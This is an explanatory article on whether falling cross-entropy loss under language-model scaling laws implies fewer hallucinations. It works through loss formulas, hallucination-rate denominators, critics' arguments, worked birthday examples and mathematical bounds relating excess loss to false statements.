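# Cross-entropy scaling laws and hallucination: what falling loss shows, and what a loss that counts false statements would need

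## What the loss, the scaling laws and the hallucination rate each measure

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every word that might come next. It writes answers, summaries and essays by repeatedly drawing a word from those probabilities and adding it to the text. Some of what it writes is fluent but false, and such statements are called hallucinations. Developers have found that a model's average error at predicting text falls in a regular way as they enlarge the model and train it on more text with more computation. The formulas that describe this fall are called scaling laws. Whether hallucinations fall along with the error is disputed, because critics object that the error in those formulas includes no count of false statements.

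### Cross-entropy loss

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For the sentence "Paris is in France", with one token per word, a model might give a probability of 0.01 to "Paris" as the opening word, 0.5 to "is" after "Paris", 0.4 to "in" after "Paris is", and 0.8 to "France" at the end. The loss on each token is minus the natural logarithm of its probability, which gives 4.61, 0.69, 0.92 and 0.22, with an average of 1.61. The same average over a large body of text is the model's cross-entropy loss, measured in nats. A token adds more to the loss the lower its probability, and adds nothing if its probability is 1.

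Many papers report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Here it is 5, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among five equally likely words. Because the loss is the logarithm of perplexity, a large change in perplexity can appear as a small change in loss. *Speculative Decoding Scaling Laws (SDSL)* (Bozorgkhoo and Molybog, 2026) reports the perplexity of several OPT models on one set of passages. It was 29.8 for the model with 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and 14.6 for the one with 66 billion. Perplexity fell by about half, but the loss fell by only about a fifth, from 3.39 to 2.68 nats.

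Minimizing this loss means choosing the parameters that make the observed text most probable, which statisticians call maximum likelihood. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, introduces the method with a coin that lands heads 17 times in 20 tosses. The probability of heads that makes this outcome most likely is 17/20, or 0.85. Over those tosses, a forecaster who gives heads a probability of 0.5 has a cross-entropy loss of 0.69 nats per toss, and one who gives it 0.85 has a loss of 0.42. If 0.85 is the coin's true rate, no forecaster can expect a loss below 0.42, which is the coin's entropy, the uncertainty in the tosses themselves. The remaining 0.27 of the first forecaster's loss is excess loss, which better knowledge of the coin could remove. Text has entropy too, because a sentence can usually continue in several reasonable ways.

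Developers minimise cross-entropy in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard term "base model" for the resulting model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, partly by showing it good answers and partly by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn high rewards more likely. Post-training often aims to reduce hallucinations, among other things. The scaling laws below describe pretraining, whereas the chatbots people use have been through both stages.

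### Two forms of the scaling law

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. They found that the loss L followed a power law in each of three quantities, so long as the other two were not holding it back:

- for the number of parameters N, L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076
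- for the number of training tokens D, L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095
- for the training compute C, spent on a model of the best size, L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

The unit of compute is the petaflop-day, which is one day of computation at 10¹⁵ operations per second. The exponents determine how quickly the loss falls. Ten times the parameters multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84, a fall of about 16%. The first formula gives 2.30 nats for a model of 1.5 billion parameters and 1.93 for one of 15 billion. Ten times the data lowers the loss by about 20%, and ten times the compute lowers it by about 11%. Halving the loss by adding parameters alone would take roughly 9,000 times as many.

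Taken literally, the 2020 formulas let the loss sink towards zero as models grow. That cannot happen if text has entropy, and Kaplan and colleagues noted that the curves would have to flatten somewhere. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put the floor into the formula. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and fitted

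L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The term with N is the shortfall of a network of limited size, even a perfectly trained one, and the term with D is the shortfall from training on a limited amount of text. E is the loss that an ideal predictor would still have, which Hoffmann and colleagues identify with the entropy of natural text. It plays the part of the 0.42 nats in the coin example, and L minus E is the excess loss.

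E is estimated as the level at which the fitted curve flattens out, so its value depends on the fit. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published graph, fitted the same formula again and got E = 1.82. The 2022 team later confirmed that its original fitting program had stopped too early. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the size of Hoffmann and colleagues' Chinchilla, the original constants, before rounding, give a loss of 1.92 nats, of which 0.23 is excess. The refitted constants give 1.97 and 0.16. The correction therefore raises the predicted loss by less than 3% but lowers the excess, the part a better model could remove, by almost a third.

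The floor also changes the effect of a tenfold increase in parameters. For that same model, with the data held fixed, the original 2022 fit predicts that total loss falls by only about 2%, although the term with N shrinks by more than half. The 16% fall in the 2020 form applies to models that have all the data they can use, within the range of sizes that Kaplan and colleagues studied.

*Unraveling the Mystery of Scaling Laws* (Su, Tian and colleagues, 2024) confirmed the 2020 form for models of up to 33 billion parameters but found that its constants shift with the training data, the length of text the model can take in, and the way text is split into tokens. Comparing a loss of 1.9 for one model with 2.1 for another therefore means little unless both were measured on the same text, split in the same way. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that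 the 2022 formula described its original data well, but when fitted to smaller runs, it predicted larger ones less accurately as the gap in compute widened.

### Hallucinations and their three denominators

A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model produces. Spelling mistakes are also errors, but they are not hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, an openly released model, was asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

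Work on summaries and document search commonly uses a different definition, under which a hallucination is a statement that the given source does not support. If a model summarises an article about a town and adds the town's correct population, which the article omits, the addition is unsupported but true. If the article gives the wrong population and the model repeats it, the statement is supported but false. A rate of unsupported statements can therefore move differently from a rate of false ones, so the two kinds of figure should not be compared.

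Researchers often measure false statements with short factual questions that each have a single right answer. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes one such test, in which every response is correct, incorrect or "not attempted". The last category is abstention, an answer such as "I don't know" that makes no factual claim. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of outputs that are hallucinations, but researchers disagree on which outputs to count in the total.

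OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an article that accompanied the paper by Kalai and colleagues, gives SimpleQA results for two of the company's models. Per 100 questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 right and 26 wrong and abstained on 52. The older o4-mini got 24 right and 75 wrong and abstained on one. Three hallucination rates follow for each model:

| Wrong answers divided by | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
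|---|---|---|
| all questions | 26 / 100 = 26% | 75 / 100 = 75% |
| questions attempted | 26 / 48 = 54% | 75 / 99 = 76% |
| questions not answered correctly | 26 / 78 = 33% | 75 / 76 = 99% |

All three denominators are in use. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers over all questions, which shows how often a user who asks something will get a falsehood. It separately reports wrong answers over attempted questions as "selective risk", which shows how far to trust an answer once the model has given one. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of knowledge across many fields, divides by the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, including abstentions and partly correct answers. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), which tests medical assistants, does much the same. This third version shows how often a model makes up an answer when it does not have the right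 one.

The choice of denominator can reverse a trend. Suppose a successor to gpt-5-thinking-mini correctly answers 30 of the questions on which the old model abstained, and nothing else changes. Out of 100 questions, it now gets 52 right and 26 wrong, and abstains on 22. Its hallucination rate over all questions is still 26%. The rate over attempted questions has improved from 54% to 33%, while the rate over questions not answered correctly has worsened from 33% to 54%. Larger models generally recall more facts, so any claim that hallucination rises or falls with scale must include the denominator.

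Every version of the hallucination rate is hard to interpret without the accuracy or the abstention rate, because a model that always abstains never hallucinates. *KGHaluBench* (2026) checks what models write about particular entities. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave descriptions that matched the reference in 38.80% of cases, but their hallucination rates over all questions were 30.00% and 58.67%, respectively, because Llama abstained more often. GPT-oss-20B declined to answer 55.93% of the questions, which reduces false statements but also makes the model less useful.

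### Calibration

Calibration means that the probabilities a model gives to outcomes match how often those outcomes occur. Kalai and colleagues explain it with a weather forecaster, following work by the statistician Dawid from 1982. The forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, and the same holds for every other percentage the forecaster uses. Similarly, if a language model is calibrated, about seven in ten of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.7 should be right.

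A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without knowing much. Suppose it rains on 60 days out of 200. Someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated. So is someone who forecasts 90% on 50 of those days, 45 of which are wet, and 10% on the other 150, 15 of which are wet. The first forecaster's cross-entropy is 0.61 nats per day, and the second's is 0.33. Lower loss can therefore come from more knowledge or better calibration, and a model can improve in either without a matching change in the other.

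### Whose text the average is over

Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, notes from a lecture at MIT, define the loss and the hallucination rate almost side by side. Write p for the distribution of the training text and q for the distribution of what the model itself would write. Then

- the cross-entropy loss is the average of −log q(x) over texts x drawn from p
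- the hallucination rate is the share of false statements among texts x drawn from q, abstentions included in the total

A program computes the loss from the probability the model assigns to each token of existing text, which doesn't require knowing whether the text is true. Measuring a hallucination rate requires the model to generate new text and a verifier to label it true or false. The verifier can be a list of reference answers, a search-based checker, another model or a person.

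The loss is therefore an average over text that people wrote, while the hallucination rate is an average over text that the model writes. In the sentence about Paris, the model gave "France" a probability of 0.8 and left 0.2 for all other words. The loss on that token depends only on the 0.8, but how often the model completes the sentence falsely depends on how much of the 0.2 went to "Europe" and how much to "Spain".

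## The argument that falling loss says nothing about factuality

Critics of scaling can argue from the definitions of loss and hallucination alone:

1. Scaling laws predict cross-entropy loss.
2. That loss depends only on the probabilities a model gives to text that people wrote, and not on whether the model's own statements are true.
3. Therefore a fall in loss, however predictable, is no sign that the model will make fewer false statements.

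The premises are true by definition, but the conclusion does not follow from them alone. A barometer measures air pressure, not rain, yet falling pressure is good evidence of rain. Loss and hallucination could be correlated in the same way if they share a cause, and knowledge of facts is an obvious candidate.

The argument can support three conclusions of different strength:

- The measurement claim: loss is not a measure of hallucination. Two models can have the same loss and make false statements at very different rates.
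- The prediction claim: loss does not predict hallucination. Someone who knows how far the loss will fall still cannot forecast whether the hallucination rate will fall.
- The impossibility claim: lower loss cannot reduce hallucination, because nothing a model learns by predicting text bears on what is true.

A single example is enough to prove the measurement claim or to refute the impossibility claim. The prediction claim is empirical and depends on how loss and factuality have moved across many models.

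### Who makes which claim

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, made the best-known version of the argument in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), an essay for the magazine Nautilus. He wrote that Kaplan and colleagues had studied how success at predicting words scales, and that predicting words is not the same as comprehension. This is the measurement claim, applied to comprehension. The essay also offers some evidence for the prediction claim. Marcus cited research from DeepMind and elsewhere in which models larger than GPT-3 had begun to falter on truthfulness, and a Google paper which concluded that larger models of this type were more fluent but no more trustworthy. He added that scaling laws are observations, like the trend in computer chips known as Moore's law, and may stop holding. That is a doubt about whether the loss will keep falling, not about whether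 a lower loss would make models more truthful.

In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) reprinted the two central paragraphs and added new cases. Elon Musk had said that the chatbot Grok 3 used 15 times the compute of Grok 2. When Marcus tried Grok 3, its output included a confident report of a magnitude 5.6 earthquake in Billings, Montana, that never happened. The case shows that hallucination persisted despite a large increase in compute, but without a rate it cannot show whether the increase made hallucination rarer.

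Marcus comes nearest to the impossibility claim in *CONFIRMED*, a post from late 2024, where he wrote that there is "no principled solution to hallucinations" in systems that have only the statistics of language and no explicit representation of facts. But solving hallucination means eliminating it, and he has granted that scale can reduce errors. He looked back at his essay in a later piece, *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, and wrote that scaling had "undeniably helped" without solving any of the problems he had listed. So he holds the measurement claim and, on the evidence of 2022, a form of the prediction claim, but he does not hold that lower loss leaves the number of false statements unchanged.

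Bloggers and forum writers have applied the argument explicitly to hallucination. Abbott, in *"Why language models hallucinate" — according to OpenAI*, replied to the article by Kalai and colleagues that developers train language models to produce fluent language, not valid statements, so nobody should expect the models to tell valid statements from invalid ones. The point about training is the measurement claim. The conclusion about what trained models can do goes further, and there is evidence against it. OpenAI's calibration charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the model was well calibrated after pretraining alone, so the options it gave a high probability were usually right. Training on text had therefore given it some ability to separate true answers from false ones, although nobody had labelled the text true or false.

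*Why do LLMs hallucinate*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a more careful version of the point. When a base model is asked who is the president of Russia in 2080, nothing by default leads it to check whether its knowledge covers the question. The post concludes that developers have to reshape the training objective to get a consistent "I don't know". One way is to keep the cross-entropy loss and change the training data. This would not work if the impossibility claim were true.

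Bouyamourn (2023), in *Why LLMs Hallucinate, And How To Get (Evidential) Closure*, states the argument formally. Let C be the training text, P a prompt and V a complete list of what is and is not true of the world. The model learns a distribution over sentences that depends on C and P but not on V, so if V changes while C and P stay the same, the most probable answer also stays the same. For example, Joe Biden won the 2020 American presidential election, but with some corpora and prompts the most probable sentence may be that Donald Trump won it.

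Two theorems follow. The first is that the most probable sentence need not be true, and the second is that this holds even if every sentence in the training text is true. A model can write sentences that appear nowhere in its training text, and a new sentence can resemble true ones without being true. For example, from "Anna lives in Lyon" and "Boris lives in Oslo", a model may produce "Anna lives in Oslo". The second theorem applies only to models that still have some excess loss, because a model that exactly reproduced the distribution of wholly true text would write nothing false. If the text contains falsehoods, even a model with no excess loss will repeat them as often as people wrote them.

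Bouyamourn's proof holds the corpus fixed and changes the world, but real corpora change with the world. Had Trump won in 2020, newspapers would have printed different sentences, and a model trained on them would have given a different answer. The theorems therefore show that low loss does not guarantee truth, which is the measurement claim. They do not show how often the most probable sentence is false, or whether that happens less often as loss falls. Bouyamourn proposes a check outside the predictor that discards any output unless it paraphrases a claim for which the model has evidence.

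Another complaint about scaling laws is that they predict only a model's loss, while its users care about what it can do. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, develop this complaint by distinguishing a weak hypothesis from a strong one. The weak hypothesis is that loss on unseen text falls as a power law of compute. Researchers could refute it by finding that the curve flattens, but it is of little interest unless lower loss brings new abilities. The strong hypothesis is that new abilities appear as loss falls. No result could refute it, because its supporters do not say which abilities will appear or when. The paper is about abilities in general. A testable version of the strong hypothesis for hallucination would have to specify in advance a test, a level of loss, and the hallucination rate expected at that level.

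Rushing and Gomez-Lavin treat the link between loss and ability as unproven, which is a weaker claim than saying there is no link. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) provides some evidence for one. It defines an ability as emergent if models with lower pretraining loss have it and models with higher loss lack it, and reports that such abilities appear under continuous scoring as well as all-or-nothing scoring. This counts against a general form of the prediction claim. It is weaker evidence about hallucination, since a model can answer more questions correctly and still make up answers to the rest.

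### Predicting text and knowing facts

The main reply to the critics is that nobody can predict factual text well without knowing the facts. In a 2023 interview that Rushing and Gomez-Lavin quote, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it. For example, a model can predict from grammar and style that "The capital of Mongolia is" will probably continue with the name of a city, but it can put most of the probability on Ulaanbaatar only if it knows the fact. A model that knows the facts stated in a text therefore has a lower loss on them.

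Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made a related reply to Marcus in 2022. Marcus had conceded that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to answer any given example correctly, but he attributed this to more data about how people use words and saw no sign of a model of the world. Alexander answered that pattern prediction may turn into a model of the world as it grows deeper. He put Marcus's test questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right against GPT-3's 63%, and observed that five-year-olds are not missing a part of the brain that adults have. He was close to 50% confident in this account. The exchange was about practical reasoning, so it bears on factual recall only indirectly.

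The reply is right about the direction of the effect but doesn't establish its size. A model can lower its loss for a long time by learning grammar, style and topic before it learns who lives where. People also write false things, and a model that predicts a conspiracy forum well gives high probability to the false claims its members would write. Some facts, such as birthdays, can't be inferred from any pattern, so a model has to either learn them from its training text or guess.

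### A birthday the model does not know

Suppose the training text repeats a question about one person's birthday many times. Half the replies are "I don't know", and half give the correct date. We treat each reply as a single unit and ignore leap years. A model that has not learned the date has no basis for favoring any of the 365 possible dates, and 364 of them are wrong (MIT lecture notes).

If this model puts half its probability on "I don't know" and spreads the rest evenly, each date gets 0.5/365, or about 0.0014. Its loss is ½ × 0.69 for the abstentions plus ½ × 6.59 for the dates, or 3.64 nats. If it puts 99% on "I don't know" instead, the loss is ½ × 0.01 plus ½ × 10.51, or 5.26 nats. The table adds four models. Its last column gives the share of all replies, including abstentions, that are false.

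| Model | Probability of "I don't know" | Probability of the correct date | Loss (nats) | False replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date unknown, nearly always guesses | 1% | 0.27% | 5.26 | 99% |
| Date unknown, abstains as often as the text | 50% | 0.14% | 3.64 | 50% |
| Date unknown, usually abstains | 90% | 0.03% | 4.15 | 10% |
| Date unknown, nearly always abstains | 99% | 0.003% | 5.26 | 1% |
| Date half learned | 50% | 25% | 1.04 | 25% |
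| Date known | 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 0% |

The model that nearly always guesses has exactly the same loss as the one that nearly always abstains, but it makes false statements about a hundred times as often. The critics are therefore right about the measurement claim. Lower loss can even come with more hallucination: going from 99% abstention to 50% cuts the loss by 1.6 nats and raises the share of false replies from 1% to 50%. Half the replies in the text are abstentions, so among models that have not learned the date, the one with the lowest loss also abstains half the time and guesses otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, that a base model cannot be calibrated if it never errs.

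The last two rows refute the impossibility claim. As the model learns the date, its loss falls from 3.64 to 1.04 to 0.69, and its false replies fall from 50% to 25% to none. So whether hallucination rises or falls as the loss falls depends on what the model has learned. Learning the fact makes false replies rarer. Learning how often people admit ignorance makes false replies more common if the model previously abstained more than people do, and rarer if it abstained less.

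The example favors cross-entropy by assuming that half the replies are "I don't know". People who don't know a stranger's birthday rarely write about it. If only one reply in a hundred were an abstention, a model that had not learned the date would reach its lowest loss by guessing 99% of the time.

The example also leaves out any gains from learning more facts, because it fixes in advance whether the model has learned the date. Larger models generally learn more facts, which moves them towards the bottom of the table, but new training text also adds facts they can get wrong. In the controlled setting of *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* (2024), longer training lowered the hallucination rate, while a larger set of facts raised it for a model of fixed size.

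Alexander returned to the subject in *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), which compares the model to a pupil who has not studied and invents an essay on the cotton gin, including a fictitious historian called John Smith. Most pupils would be too embarrassed to try this for a one-in-a-million chance of being right. In training, however, a correct guess earns a reward and a wrong one carries no penalty, so the model does best by guessing every time. Kalai and colleagues similarly argue that standard training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

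For cross-entropy, "costs nothing" is a little too strong, because any probability a model puts on a false date is taken away from the reply that actually occurs, which raises the loss. But the loss includes no extra penalty for falsehood. Probability put on a wrong date raises it as much as the same probability put on an unneeded "I don't know", which is why the first and fourth rows of the table are equal.

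Alexander argues against the view that hallucination proves that models are blind pattern-matchers. If training rewards guessing, even a system with a fair idea of what it knows will guess, so its guesses don't prove that it lacks one. He thus accepts that pretraining does not penalise false statements, but denies that this shows much about what models know. He also expects post-training, rather than lower pretraining loss, to reduce hallucination. He overstates when he writes that a model starts out hallucinating 100% of the time, since in the example a base model that has learned the date gives no false replies before any post-training.

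### One fact among a hundred tokens

The birthday example scored only the reply to a question. The average loss on ordinary text includes every token, and most tokens carry no fact that a model could get wrong. Suppose one token in 100 carries a fact, and a model raises the probability of that token from 0.01 to 0.5. The loss on that token falls by 3.91 nats, but the average over all 100 falls by only 0.039 nats.

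The average loss would drop by the same amount if the model learned no facts but raised the probability of each of the other 99 tokens, which are ordinary words, by 4%, say from 0.50 to 0.52. For comparison, the original formula of Hoffmann and colleagues predicts a fall of about 0.046 nats when a model of Chinchilla's size gets ten times the parameters. A fall of that size could come with a lot of new factual knowledge or almost none.

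Dilution can also count against the critics' argument. A fall of 0.039 nats is about 2% of Chinchilla's total loss of 1.97 nats, as refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues, but almost a quarter of the excess loss of 0.16 nats. Large models already predict grammar and common phrases well, so facts may make up a large share of what they still have to learn. If so, late reductions in loss would come disproportionately from facts. To test this, researchers would have to score the fact-bearing tokens separately.

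Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove an extreme case of dilution. They study models that must copy a string of zeros and ones. If a model of a common type can confidently copy one kind of string at any length, it must copy some other strings wrongly, and as these grow longer, its average loss on them approaches its average loss on the strings it copies correctly. In their experiments, one string was all zeros and the other was all zeros except for a final one. A model that keeps repeating zeros gets every digit of the second string right except the last. If it gives that last digit a probability of 0.001, the loss on that digit is 6.9 nats, which adds only 0.007 to the average over 1,000 digits. The researchers saw the losses converge both in a small model trained only on copying and, with more noise, in Google's Gemma 3 4B.

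The same paper also considers models that choose between two options with the same confidence every time, and shows that a more accurate model can have the higher loss if it is overconfident. A model that is right 90% of the time and always gives its choice a probability of 0.99 has a loss of 0.47 nats. A model that is right only 85% of the time, but always gives its choice a probability of 0.85, has a loss of 0.42 nats. Choosing the model with the lower loss would therefore mean more wrong answers. This supports the prediction claim for comparisons between models that differ in calibration. When two models in this setting are equally well calibrated and both do better than chance, the more accurate one has the lower loss.

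Even when a model is trained on facts, its average loss can rise during a training run without a matching fall in factual recall. In *When Mean CE Fails*, Guo, Dennis and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on invented facts. After an initial phase of learning, the model's average loss on held-out data rose substantially while its accuracy at recalling facts stayed near its peak. Average loss can rise this way if the model assigns extremely low probability to a few tokens, and the paper proposes the median loss as a better guide. The experiment fine-tuned a small model, so it does not show that the same happens along a pretraining scaling curve.

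The loss also scores each token after a passage that a person wrote, whereas a model writing an answer continues from its own earlier words, including any mistakes. Cao (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compared models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and found that larger and smaller models accumulate error at similar rates as they generate text. The paper measures error as growing randomness in the output, not as a count of false statements. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, reports that larger models make fewer unsupported claims at the start of a response but get worse faster, relative to that start, as the response goes on.

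### Coveney and Succi on small exponents

Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, are also pessimistic about scaling, but their objection is nearly the opposite of the one above. They treat the loss in the 2020 formulas as a measure of error and object that it falls too slowly. They compare it with Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a quantity by random sampling. The Monte Carlo error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so making it ten times smaller takes 100 times as many samples. With an exponent of 0.1, which Coveney and Succi call generous to language models, the same improvement takes 10¹⁰ (ten billion) times the resources. With the exponent of 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues found for compute, it takes 10²⁰ times.

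The arithmetic is correct for the formulas they use, but those formulas have no floor, and improving factual knowledge would never require a loss below the entropy of text. The loss above that entropy shrinks faster. In the fit by Hoffmann and colleagues, its exponents are 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data, so cutting both of its terms to a tenth would take about 870 times the parameters and 3,700 times the data. Training compute grows roughly with the product of the two, so this would take around three million times the compute, which is still enormous but far below ten billion, let alone 10²⁰.

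Coveney and Succi concede that the loss is only a "pseudo-metric". They write that zero loss is not obviously the right target and that slight mispredictions of the next word often do no harm, so a falling loss is not necessarily a sign of better predictions. This is the measurement claim again, and it weakens their conclusion, because if the loss does not measure factual error, a small exponent for the loss does not show that factual error falls slowly. In the birthday example, learning the date divides the loss by about five and removes all the false replies.

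## What the mathematics of cross-entropy implies about false statements

If the training text contains no falsehoods, a model's excess loss limits how often the model can write one. This limit follows from the definitions of the loss and the hallucination rate, and it counts against the strongest versions of the critics' argument. However, other theorems show that a model that has minimised its loss well must still write some falsehoods, and that the amount depends on how often facts recur in the training text.

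### A ceiling from the excess loss

As before, p is the distribution of the training text and q is the distribution of what the model writes. The excess loss is the average of log(p(x)/q(x)) over texts x drawn from p, which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Let h be the hallucination rate over everything the model writes, with abstentions counted as true. If every text in p is true, then:

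1. The model writes a true text with probability 1 − h, which is at least the average of q(x)/p(x) over texts drawn from p.
2. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, so log(1 − h) is at least the average of log(q(x)/p(x)), which is minus the excess loss.
3. Hence h ≤ 1 − exp(−excess loss).

This is a case of the data-processing inequality. Sorting the outcomes of two distributions into broader classes, here "true" and "false", never makes the distributions easier to tell apart.

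An excess of 0.05 nats on a short answer caps the hallucination rate at 4.9%. In the birthday example, the model that had half learned the date had an excess of 0.35 nats, which caps its false replies at 29%; the actual figure was 25%. The excess loss alone cannot give a tighter cap, because a model that puts a share h of its probability on falsehoods and otherwise matches the distribution of the text perfectly has an excess of exactly −log(1 − h).

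The impossibility claim therefore fails in general, not just for one birthday. If the training text is true, hallucination falls to zero as the excess loss falls to zero. The prediction claim also fails once the excess loss is small enough to guarantee a low hallucination rate. At higher losses it still stands, because a decrease in the upper bound on the hallucination rate does not force the rate itself to fall. For example, a model's rate of false replies could rise from 2% to 20% while the upper bound falls from 50% to 30%.

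Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2024), in *No Free Lunch*, prove a closely related result. If the training text is wholly true, and the model's probability for any set of texts differs from the true probability by at most ε, then the model's hallucination rate is at most ε. They add that the second condition is demanding, because the available models must be able to approximate the distribution of the text and there must be enough text to learn it from. Nobody can verify either requirement in practice, because the true distribution is unknown.

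### Length, errors in the text and unknown entropy

The ceiling depends on the excess loss for the whole text, whereas scaling laws report an average loss per token. At an excess of 0.1 nats per token, a 200-token answer has a total excess of 20 nats and a ceiling of 99.9999998%, which rules out almost nothing. Even for a short answer, the ceiling is low only if the excess per token is very small. In the original fit by Hoffmann and colleagues, a model of Chinchilla's size has an excess of 0.23 nats per token. If that average held for a ten-token answer, the ceiling would be 90%. Cutting the excess to a tenth would lower the ceiling to 21%, but on the same fit this would take about three million times the compute.

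Real training text also contains falsehoods. If 2% of its answers are false, the same inequality gives a ceiling of about 9.9% for an excess of 0.05 nats, compared with 4.9% for clean text.

Using the ceiling requires knowing the excess loss, and therefore the entropy of the text. The two published estimates of that entropy from the same experiments, 1.69 and 1.82 nats per token, differ by 0.13, which adds up to 1.3 nats over ten tokens. That is far more than the excess of 0.05 nats that would guarantee a low rate of false statements. But when questions have a single right answer in a fixed format, the entropy is zero and the loss equals the excess, so a loss of 0.05 nats per answer guarantees that at most 4.9% of answers are false.

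A held-out sample, meaning text kept out of training, may also be unable to establish the average loss. The loss on a single text has no upper limit, and *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) points out that it is infinite if the model gives zero probability to a text that occurs. Methods that certify an average from a sample usually need such a limit. *CELEUS* (2026), which presents a method for estimating a model's risk from few labelled examples, uses the largest loss observed in its pool of examples as the limit in its cross-entropy experiment. It therefore offers the results only as an empirical comparison, not as a check of its guarantee.

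Suppose one document in 10,000 has an excess loss of 5,000 nats. Such documents add 0.5 nats to the average, yet about nine in ten held-out samples of 1,000 documents would contain none of them and so would badly understate the average loss. Leaving out these rare documents hardly changes the ceiling on hallucination. If the other 9,999 have an average excess of 0.05 nats, the model must still give true text a probability of at least 0.9999 × exp(−0.05), so the ceiling is 4.9% however badly the model predicts the rare documents.

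Unverified loss is therefore a smaller obstacle than unknown entropy. Even if both problems were solved, the ceiling would cover only prompts like those in the training text, and people may ask a chatbot about obscure subjects far more often than that text discusses them.

### The Is-It-Valid problem

Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on the hallucination rate by comparing writing valid text with recognizing it. A model that writes only valid text has in effect rejected every invalid candidate, so writing valid text should be at least as hard as telling it from errors. Let V be the set of valid texts, including abstentions, and let E be the set of plausible errors (not the floor in the scaling law, which is also written E). Kalai and colleagues again assume that the training text contains no errors.

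The recognition task, which they call Is-It-Valid, works as follows. A fair coin decides whether the next text comes from the training distribution or is an error picked uniformly from E, and a classifier has to tell which. Any language model can serve as the classifier. It labels a text valid if it gives the text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and labels it an error otherwise. For any base model,

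hallucination rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at that one threshold. If the model assigns a probability above 1/|E| to 30% of training texts and to 40% of the texts it writes, δ is 0.1.

The proof adds up probabilities on the two sides of the threshold:

1. Twice the misclassification rate equals the share of training text below the threshold plus the share of E above it.
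2. Each error above the threshold has a probability greater than 1/|E|. The share of E above the threshold is therefore at most the probability that the model writes one of those errors.
3. The share of training text below the threshold is at most the share of the model's own text below it, plus δ.
4. The model's own text below the threshold consists of errors and valid texts. There are at most |V| such valid texts, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they contribute at most |V|/|E|.

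Adding the pieces shows that twice the misclassification rate is at most the sum of the model's error rate, |V|/|E| and δ. Rearranging this inequality gives the bound.

The birthday example shows how close the bound can be. In it, V has two members, "I don't know" and the correct date, and E has 364, the incorrect dates.

| Model | Misclassification rate | δ | Floor | False replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
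| Date known, matches the text | 0% | 0 | none | 0% |
| Always abstains | 25% | 0.50 | none | 0% |
| Date unknown, abstains half the time | 25% | 0 | 49.5% | 49.9% |
| Date unknown, abstains 99% of the time | 25% | 0.49 | 0.5% | 1.0% |

The perfect model can have an error rate of zero under the bound because it identifies the correct date. The model that always abstains doesn't identify the date, but its miscalibration cancels the rest of the bound. Its loss is infinite because it assigns no probability to a date that sometimes appears in the text. A model could also avoid errors by repeating only true training examples. Kalai and colleagues set aside both this model and the one that always abstains, because neither estimates the distribution of the text.

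The bound is useless when few wrong answers are possible. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so the term |V|/|E| alone subtracts at least 1. For questions with exactly one right answer out of C choices and no option to abstain, Kalai and colleagues prove another version without a calibration term. In this version, the error rate is at least 2(1 − 1/C) times the lowest misclassification rate that any model of the given type can reach.

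Some errors come from a poor model, and a better one can remove them. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives the example of trigram models, which choose each word by looking only at the previous two. Such a model has to continue "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He". The last two words are identical, so the model cannot distinguish the case where "her mind" should follow from the case where "his mind" should, and it errs at least half the time across the two sentences. A model that uses more of the sentence avoids this error. Similarly, DeepSeek-V3 was asked ten times to count the Ds in DEEPSEEK, which has one, and answered 2 or 3 each time. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly.

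### Why minimising cross-entropy makes δ small

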